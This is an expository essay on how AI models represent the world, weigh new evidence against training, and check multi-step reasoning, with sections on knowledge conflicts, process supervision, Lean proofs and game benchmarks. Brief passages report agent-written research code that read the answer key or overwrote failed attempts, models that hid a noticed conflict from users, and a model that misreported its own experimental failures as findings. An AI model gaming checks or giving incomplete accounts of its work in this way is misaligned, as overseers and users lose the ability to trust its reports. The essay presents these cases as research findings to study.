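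They also separate questions that the original hypothesis combines. Networks may share a structure that is inaccurate, and even an accurate structure may not describe reality at its most fundamental level. For example, the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are likely to be close to pictures of serpents, but this agreement is not evidence that dragons exist.

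Networks can also resemble each other because engineers built them alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors for simulated control tasks, such as steering through a maze, on top of different vision networks. The predictors built on transformers mostly grew more alike during training, while the one built on a ResNet, an older design, stayed different. Succeeding at a task evidently doesn't require one particular internal structure. The ResNet-based system was worse at planning on most tasks, which could explain why it didn't converge on those, but in the maze it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based systems, and its internal states were still the least similar.

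Landau and Keren object that similarity between networks doesn't settle what their states represent. Their objection applies to comparisons of near neighbours as much as to CKA. They recommend studying what a state does in a particular task and which other parts of the network use it, as Li and colleagues did when they changed a disc on the Othello board. Which things count as near also depends on the task. A whale is close to a shark in shape but close to a cow in how it feeds its young. Two networks that both put the whale beside the shark may have learned the same true fact about shape or made the same mistake about biology, and measuring their agreement can't show which.

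## When present evidence contradicts training, 2021 to 2026

A network can contain a good map of a town and still give wrong directions, because the map shows the town as the training text describes it. Suppose a user types "Mill Lane is closed", but the model learned from dozens of guidebooks that it is open. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. It tests correction more directly than a probe does, because researchers know what the model learned, choose the new evidence, and can see which of the two decides the answer.

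### Germany or Taiwan

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model that goes by the passage answers "Taiwan", and one that goes by its training answers "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and measured

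M = p_o/(p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of answers that give the original name and p_s is the share that give the substitute.

The main model was T5, a Google language model, trained further on a set of real search questions. M was 29.5 percent for questions from that set and 27.1 percent for new questions whose answers had appeared in it, but 1.5 percent for new questions whose answers had not. So the model gave an old answer mainly when this further training had included it. For familiar answers, M also rose with model size, from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion.

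The training data helps explain this habit. Developers usually train such a model on passages found by a search program, some of which don't contain the answer, so remembering answers lowers the loss. Models trained on less relevant passages ignored passages more often later. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, M fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 33 to 40 percent.

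### The capital of France

Changing one word in a passage often makes it clash with the rest of the text. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sentence that names London as the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting a different answer. One passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes the royal palace there.

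Xie and colleagues first asked each model questions without any documents and had it write down the background to each answer. They kept only the questions for which the model gave the same answer after reading that background, so the remaining answers were fairly firm. When every passage they gave a model contradicted its answer, ChatGPT kept the answer only 3.7 percent of the time, GPT-4 8.9 percent and Google's PaLM2 15.8 percent. Some of the passages corrected a mistake the model had made, but many were false.

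The models changed their answers much less often when the evidence was mixed. Given one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept that answer more than 60 percent of the time, and about 80 percent for the most popular subjects. The order of the passages also mattered, although it has no bearing on which answer is correct. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came last.

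### Three kinds of conflict

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts these two studies. It reports that models ignored the document about 47 percent of the time in the first and followed it about 96 percent of the time in the second. The 96 percent matches ChatGPT's result. The 47 percent is a less faithful summary, since Longpre and colleagues' headline figure is 29.5 percent and their results vary widely with the model and the questions. The gap between the two studies is large with either figure.

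Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the documents, and argues that quality matters most when a model sees only one document. Jeripity Venkata also argues that how well the model knows the fact matters most if it has already given its own answer, and that the user's instruction matters most if the user says which source to use. To test these claims, Jeripity Venkata gave five models a false sentence about a film, a book or a person, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

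| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

In the middle column, Claude gave up its answer 95 percent of the time for obscure subjects and 72 percent for well-known ones. A model's own answer also had to appear in an earlier turn of the conversation to have much effect. When the user merely told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, it still followed the false sentence 98 percent of the time.

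The study didn't vary how coherent the documents were, so it can't confirm the explanation of the original gap. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence because they gave the same models both kinds of passage. The models tended to keep their answers when a single name had changed and to give them up when the whole passage was fluent. If coherence explains the difference, a model that ignores the passage about Taiwan isn't always failing to correct itself, because the rest of the passage can be good evidence that somebody has altered a word.

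In the last column, the instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 went from almost always adopting the document's claim to almost never doing so, although the sentence stating it was the same. A model that repeats a document may be doing what it takes the user to want, just as a pupil who has to answer from a worksheet may write "Taiwan" without believing it. The model's answer in these tests doesn't by itself show whether it would rely on the claim for anything else.

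### Trusting the document too much

A model that accepts news of a closed road may also accept a false report that the road is open. Many of the questions in the previous study were obscure, and GPT-5.5 could answer only 62 percent of them without help, so it often had no correct answer to abandon. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping only questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. They then gave the models realistic documents that supported a wrong answer.

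On multiple-choice questions, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Those that did were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and two models with publicly available weights sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. That omission matters even when the final choice is reasonable, because users can check a conflict they know about. In a second experiment, users asked the models to use the false document to write things such as an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often when the stakes were high.

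The wording of a claim also affects whether models accept it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 models with up to 30 billion weights on false claims in 19 styles. Appeals to authority persuaded the models more than "my brother believes", which is sensible if reference books are more reliable than a relative's opinion. But commands to remember the claim also worked well, as did talking to the model as if to a small child, though neither gives any evidence that the claim is true. Larger models, and those with further training to follow instructions, were less likely to accept the claims.

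Questions of opinion may have no correct answer for a model to stick to. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine leading models published arguments about 107 disputed issues and found that one-sided arguments easily changed the models' positions on many of them. They point out that anyone who controls a trusted source could use this to influence the models' users.

### The locked chest

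Nobody can say exactly how much a model should trust a stray sentence about Taiwan. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty with a small text game in which one can calculate how soon a player should give up on what it has learned. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. If the chest is normal, the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never does, but if the chest has been changed, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same word, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed can't tell whether the key jammed or the chest was changed.

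Let ν be the share of chests that have changed. After k failures with the key, the probability that this chest is one of them is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν)·0.2^k)

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails once on a normal chest. If 5 percent of chests have changed, then

π(1) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21

π(2) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.57

π(3) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008) ≈ 0.87

Suppose the player has one attempt left. The key will work with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is more likely to work once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. After the key fails once, it has a 63 percent chance of working on the next try, and the hammer has a 21 percent chance. After two failures, the key has a 35 percent chance and the hammer 57 percent. A good player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

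Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million games. The games covered 39 pairs of an obstacle and its usual tool, and the researchers used nine of these pairs for testing. A scripted player tried the usual tool first and, after k failures, switched to the alternative with probability π(k). To predict the player's moves, a model had to learn how often each kind of obstacle changed and how strongly each failure counted as evidence of a change. The models did this almost perfectly. For obstacles that changed 5 percent of the time, they gave the alternative tool a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two.

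### Learning to switch

The scripted player hedged, and so did the models. They chose the hammer about 56 percent of the time after two failures, although choosing it every time would have won more games. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. One might expect this to strengthen the habit of using the key, since the key wins most games. But the models moved towards the better bet in both directions:

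| Situation | Probability of a change | Share on the alternative before | Share after | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of obstacles change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Usual tool |
| 5% change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Alternative |
| 30% change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Alternative |

The probabilities in the fourth column are worse estimates of whether the obstacle has changed, but they lead to better decisions, and the reward depends on the decisions.

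The result was different when the original games rarely showed a timely switch. The researchers mixed in games by a second player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times. When the hammer was chosen in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Those runs instead lowered the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

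The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why. It has the model make several attempts at the same problem and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four wins, the winner scores +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A group can therefore teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. Before training starts, one can calculate how many such groups to expect:

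D = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^N]

N is the number of attempts in a group, and q is the chance that a single attempt at that group's problem switches in time and wins. The sum runs over all the groups. One run in ten learned to switch when D was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, nine of ten runs learned to switch, but in groups of 256, only one did. The larger groups covered only 400 problems. If 5 percent of chests have changed, about 20 of those problems involve a changed chest, and the hammer can't win on the rest. So D stays well below 35 even if all 20 groups find the hammer. When the same 400 problems were repeated eight times, all ten runs succeeded. With four to eight times the usual training, 15 of 20 runs also learned the switch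 that had appeared in only 1 in 232 decisions.

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine test obstacles or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. The model had evidently learned something more general than which tool opens which chest.

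The models were very small, with at most 85 million weights, and were trained in an artificial world with a vocabulary of 108 words. The figure of 35 is specific to that world and training method, and it changed when the researchers used a different learning rate or optimiser. They also tried OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model. As one would expect, it switched less often after one failure where its expectations were stronger, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the reinforcement learning.

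### When a wall is no longer a wall

Unlike the chest game, where a player has to infer that something has changed, the puzzle game Baba Is You displays its rules as blocks of text on the board. "WALL IS STOP" means that walls block the way, and a player can push the blocks around to make walls passable or even become a wall. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on levels with familiar rules, levels with rules that contradict common sense (such as safe lava), and levels whose rules change during play.

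| Player | Familiar rules | Contrary rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves directly | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves directly | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 96% | 82% | 78% |

The two models often kept treating a wall as an obstacle even when, under the rule on the board, it wasn't one, much as robot policies repeated a demonstrated movement after an object had moved. Newer models have since replaced both.

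Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly models preferred the next move that followed from the rule over the one that common sense suggested. When the rules were in plain English, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 favoured common sense more strongly than the 8-billion-weight version did. When the rules were written as computer code, the larger version favoured the rule, plausibly because the English word "wall" has many associations, while a line of code that assigns a property to a variable has fewer. Larger models don't necessarily play worse, though. Qwen2.5-72B won more of the contrary levels than Qwen2.5-7B, both when choosing moves directly and when writing programs.

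They then trained the small Qwen model to turn the rules on the board into a program that predicts what each move will do. A separate search program used those predictions to choose moves. The training examples came in pairs, with the same board v but contradictory rules r⁺ and r⁻, which called for different programs c⁺ and c⁻. The loss was

L = −log P(c⁺ | v, r⁺) − 2 log P(c⁻ | v, r⁻)

A model that uses only the board can't predict both programs, so it has to use the rules. The finished system won 76 percent of the contrary levels and 62 percent of the changing ones. Some of this success comes from the search program, so a fairer comparison is with a model that had the same search program but ordinary training, which won 60 and 48 percent. On familiar levels the two systems were only about four points apart, which suggests that the paired examples mainly taught the model to follow the written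 rule when it conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict.

### How much evidence stands behind an answer

A player who has seen two chests and a player who has seen two thousand may give the same estimate of how often chests change, but the first should revise it much more readily. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models make this distinction, using coin tosses. An observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should expect heads next time with probability

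p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

Li and colleagues gave models some old tosses, followed by 16 new ones. They varied the proportion of heads in each set and measured how strongly the final answer depended on the old proportion (a) and the new one (S). The weight of the old evidence, in tosses, is

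w = 16a/S

For an ideal observer of 64 old tosses, w is 64. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, w ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were listed in full. It ranged from 9 to 151 when only the numbers of heads and tails were given, although these contain all the same relevant information. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the 64 tosses close to their full weight in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the list.

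If a model that keeps notes replaces a long record of successful trips down Mill Lane with the sentence "the lane is usually open", its current answer may stay the same. But it may now abandon that answer after one report that the lane is closed, or keep it after ten.

### Whether learned updating counts

Training data shaped how these systems weigh new evidence. T5 learned from altered passages to follow the document, the small Qwen model learned from paired rules to follow the board, and the chest players learned from 9 million games how much a failure counts. One could conclude that such systems still answer only to their data, which includes examples of revising an answer when new evidence contradicts it.

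That conclusion seems too strong, because a skill learned from past data can still respond to present evidence. People also learn from experience when to stop trusting a map. The chest player learned from old games to pick up the hammer after two failures, but it picks up the hammer in this game because the key has failed twice here. If the key had worked, it would have had no reason to.

A better objection is that the learned policy includes assumptions that may go out of date. Suppose half of all chests now change, instead of 5 percent. After one failure, the probability of a change is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 percent, and the player should switch at once. A player that still relies on the old rate puts the probability at 21 percent and tries the key again. Someone who kept finding changed chests would soon revise that rate as well. The experiment didn't test this, because the chests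 in reinforcement learning changed as often as those in the original games.

It also matters what a system has learned to defer to. A model that accepts whatever document it sees will accept news of the wall across Mill Lane, and just as readily that Néma is the capital of France. Deference in Smith's sense is owed to the world, not to the latest text about it, so this model doesn't show it. The chest player comes closer, at least within its game, because whether a key works depends on the chest, not on what anyone has written about it.

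## Checking each step of an inference, 2022 to 2026

A player who picks up the hammer after the key has failed twice acts directly on what just happened. Most reasoning puts many more steps between an observation and a decision. Suppose a model plans a trip for someone in a wheelchair. It reads a notice that Mill Lane is closed, chooses the canal path, works out how long the path takes, picks a train and books a taxi at the other end. Only the choice of path uses the notice directly. Every later step starts from something the model has already written, so an early mistake carries over into the rest of the plan, and nothing in the town can correct it until the traveller sets off. Smith wanted thought to stay accountable to the situation throughout an inference, which gets harder as the inference gets longer.

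### Fifty steps at 98 percent

Suppose that each step is right 98 percent of the time, and that whether one step is right has no bearing on whether the next one is. The probability that 50 steps are all right is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the probability becomes

0.998^50 ≈ 0.90

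Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

H = ln s / ln p

Here p is the reliability of a single step. For a 50% success rate, H is about 34 steps when p is 0.98 and about 346 when p is 0.998. An improvement of less than two percentage points, which would look minor on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

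These figures also assume that any error left standing ruins the result, that the check never damages a correct step, and that it catches every kind of error equally well. The last two assumptions matter a great deal:

| Check after each step | Chance that all 50 steps hold |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |
| Same, but also spoils one correct step in 100 | 55% |
| Repairs nine in ten of half the errors, and misses the other half | 58% |

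The last row describes a checker that shares half of the reasoner's blind spots, as may happen when a model checks its own work. Errors at different steps can also be correlated. Suppose a model misreads 2 percent of problems, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Each step is still right 98 percent of the time, but the whole chain holds in 98 percent of problems instead of 36 percent. There are fewer failures, but they are harder to notice because the steps in a misread problem are all consistent with each other.

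Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task they had made as simple as possible. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

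To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes at turn 100 when the conversation contained more wrong totals. This effect doesn't change the chance of getting every step right, because it starts only after the first mistake, but it makes recovery less likely. Models trained to reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem, perhaps because they didn't look back at their earlier answers.

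Such models also managed far longer tasks. GPT-5 could correctly add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn at least 80 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. *LEAD* (2026) still describes accuracy falling rapidly on long chains of simple steps, and argues that larger models make fewer errors per step but that those errors still compound. The formula for H fits both findings, because a lower error rate delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

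### Valid steps that don't fit the case

In the adding task, a step can fail only if the model looks up the wrong number or gets the sum wrong. The list of words is always in view and never goes out of date. Outside such a task, a step can be invalid, meaning it doesn't follow from what came before, or misapplied, meaning it does follow but its rule or concepts don't fit the case at hand.

Doctors and nurses routinely use the rule that a patient whose pulse oximeter reads 98 percent has enough oxygen. The oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. The rule can fail when a patient has breathed smoke, because smoke contains carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin in place of oxygen, and an ordinary oximeter can't distinguish the two. If a woman arrives from a house fire and reads 98 percent, the rule implies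 that she has enough oxygen, but she may be dangerously short of it.

Someone who sees only the rule, the reading and the conclusion will find no fault in the reasoning, but they might if they also smelled smoke on the woman's clothes.

A logician could fairly say that the rule was false as stated and needs an exception for carbon monoxide. With that exception written in, the error becomes a false premise that anyone can look for. But the rule also needs exceptions for cold hands and some nail varnishes, and people can write in only the exceptions that somebody has already noticed. The early symbolic programs had the same problem with their lists of facts.

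Misapplied steps are also the most likely to break the assumption of independence. If the doctor accepts the reading without question, every later decision can follow correctly from it and still be wrong.

### Rewarding steps or answers

Researchers have mostly tried to check steps in mathematics, where the problem includes all the relevant facts. They distinguish outcome supervision, which rewards a model when its final answer is right, from process supervision, which rewards it for each correct step.

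One problem in this research asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Suppose a model writes 5x = 6x + 14 and then concludes that x = 14. Its two sign errors cancel out, so outcome supervision gives the solution full marks.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models reached the right answers to grade-school problems through faulty reasoning. People read solutions with right answers and looked for the first major mistake. They found one in at least 12.4 percent of these solutions when reinforcement learning had rewarded the model directly for right answers, and in 3.8 percent for the best model trained on step-by-step labels. These figures are rough because they come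 from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The first could be anywhere from 2 to 23 percent and the second from 0.5 to 7 percent, depending on whether one rater or both had to object.

The kind of supervision made less difference to the final answers. A checker trained only on whether final answers were right agreed better with people's labels for the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. The researchers' lowest rate of hidden mistakes, 3.4 percent, came from a model that first imitated people's worked solutions and then learned from such a checker. So outcome supervision can teach something about steps, at least on easy problems with short solutions.

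Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4 before its further training) and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a checker learned to predict the marks. A second model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the checker picked the one with the highest score:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

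Each p is the checker's estimate that one step is correct. A chain of ten steps at 0.99 each scores 0.90, but if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27. This is the same multiplication as in the 50-step example, used here to find the chain least likely to contain a mistake.

The checker picked a right answer on 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were newer than the training data, the checker trained on steps picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a checker trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a simple vote among the solutions. The two checkers had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, and the checker trained on steps again did better.

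The new exams test the checker on unfamiliar questions. But exam questions include all the information needed to answer them, and they contain almost nothing like the smoke on the patient's clothes, which someone has to notice without being told.

### Step checkers since 2025

Human labels are expensive, so developers have tried to do without them. *ScalePRM* (2025), for instance, trained step checkers without ground-truth labels, including one that writes out its reasons before each verdict. These checkers are still learned models, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned checkers can be biased and may meet steps unlike those they were trained on. It also warns that a model rewarded by such a checker may learn to exploit the checker's quirks without reasoning any better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that step labels record whether a step is correct,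 not whether it leads towards a solution.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned checker with fixed rules about what each kind of step may take in and give out. If a step should produce a date but produces a name, the program rejects it, however persuasive the model's output is. But a rule about the form of the output can't detect a wrong date. The paper also notes that outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the final outcome, which makes training on steps depend on outcomes again.

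A large experiment from November 2026 suggests that what a checker has access to matters more than how carefully it reads. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes AI agents that spent twelve weeks running experiments, writing them up and reviewing each other's work. Reviewers that saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were hardly any evidence that a draft was broken. One agent tested 276 of the reviewers' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running them on the stored data. About half of the major criticisms and a fifth of the minor ones overturned a study's main conclusion.

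Many of the agents ran on the same families of models, so they shared blind spots, as in the last row of the table above. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 recent models. They found that 44 percent of the effects had largely disappeared, including five of nine about reasoning. But models' preference for their own output had grown stronger, which is a related reason for caution about models that grade their own work.

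### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A checker that reads a model's steps assumes that those steps led to the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, whether or not it is correct. If a student copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out a flawless derivation, the derivation is correct but unfaithful. The hidden mistakes that Uesato and colleagues counted are not in themselves evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because a model may have made two errors that really did cancel out.

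There is good evidence that models often use the steps they write to reach their answers. In the adding task, the largest models could not reliably chain more than six additions when they had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a version of one of those models that was trained to reason in writing, managed more than a hundred. A model that cannot reach the total without writing the steps down must be using them. The coin-toss experiment also supports this, since miscounts in the models' notes carried over into their answers.

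Other results show that what models report can differ from their reasoning. For example, models noted a conflict with a document in their reasoning but didn't mention it to the user. Among the 936 agents, an editor agent read the code behind three papers and found that each worked differently from its description. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. A third gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew the study. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent.

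None of this requires an intention to deceive, but a reviewer who checked every sentence of those papers would have been checking an inference the programs never made. Written reasoning is probably most informative when a task is too long to do without it, and least informative when a model could have reached the answer another way. One way to test the reasoning is to plant a hint in the question. If the answer changes to match the hint but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

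### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Mathematicians can now remove invalid steps from proofs almost entirely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects each inference.

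In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. If each line were a step, and each were independently right 99.9999 percent of the time, the proof would contain 17 errors on average, and the chance that it contained none would be about 1 in 24 million. Nobody could therefore trust a proof this long without checking it mechanically.

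*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a step-by-step check of a proof found by an AI model. All 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every file, and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked the 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. Rubinstein used Claude to run the checks, but fixed programs determined the results, so a blind spot shared by Claude and the model that found the proof could not have let a bad inference pass.

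Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, writes that before accepting a Lean proof, a reader has to establish that it passes the checker, that it contains no hidden axioms, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal claim. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports a similar list from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, which adds the possibility of a bug in the kernel. A machine can help with most of these, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians had in mind, because the kernel can't check that.

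A formal proof sometimes proves less than the paper claims. That same month OpenAI released a result on how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036* that the Lean version covers only procedures that never divide, while the theorem in the paper allows division. Every step of the formal proof holds, and the theorem may still be true, but the Lean check by itself doesn't establish all of it.

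The limit is easier to see outside mathematics. Somebody could enter into Lean, as a hypothesis, that every patient with a reading of 98 percent has enough oxygen, and add that the woman from the fire has that reading. Lean would accept the conclusion that she has enough oxygen, because it checks only whether each step follows the rules and doesn't check her condition. This is not a defect for pure mathematics, whose objects don't change over time.

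### Physics calculations and research tasks

Steps in theoretical physics are harder to check than those in a Lean proof but easier to check than decisions made in a hospital. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, got 49 right. If a typical solution takes 50 steps, this implies that the model got about 99.96 percent of steps right, counting those it corrected along the way.

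The researchers graded only the final numbers, so they did not check the steps directly. But unlike the small whole numbers that answer grade-school problems, these answers were hard to guess, and errors that cancelled out would rarely produce them.

At first Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. The mistakes were most likely invalid steps in the experts' working, because the questions already fixed what to calculate. A second calculation made in a different way can expose such errors, but here they were found only because the answers disagreed. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed, and some of the experts had used AI tools themselves.

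The other models made both kinds of error. GLM-5.3 got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the rest. On a problem set in a four-dimensional spacetime, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas from a related paper that are correct in five dimensions but don't apply in four. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of the ones the question specified. It didn't make this mistake without web access.

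Research at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, leaves more decisions to the model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, and that they tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks. Stopping at a first attempt can leave invalid or misapplied steps uncorrected. Rereading the write-up may reveal an invalid step, but finding a misapplied one usually requires going back to the experiment.

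In an earlier round of the same tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Counting an unanswered question as a failure is reasonable if the model had room to answer, but in those runs the models didn't. Maier describes some of the 936 agents making the same mistake when they plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance.

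Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems. Chandra and colleagues observe that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, a question and a way to make the question computable. Experts had already made those choices for the physics test. In Epoch's pilot, the model chose the settings itself, and to find the fault it would have had to question that choice and look at a few of the blank responses. Similarly, agents playing games with unknown rules often don't test their own hypotheses.

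## Agents in games with unknown rules, 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, has made 135 video games that come without stated rules, unlike the physics problems, and without a specified goal, unlike Epoch's research tasks. It introduced them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. It has to find out what the keys do, which patches of colour are objects, and what counts as winning.

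In one of the games, LS20, the player has to make a figure in the corner of the screen (the key) match another figure at the goal in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles rotate the key, and others change its colour or shape. Each move uses energy. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so the player can't read these rules off the screen.

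### Counting actions

The foundation had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. If a typical successful player needed h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game of six levels, an agent that plays the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 percent. An agent that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent. The average person doesn't score 100 percent either. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, estimated that the average tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games.

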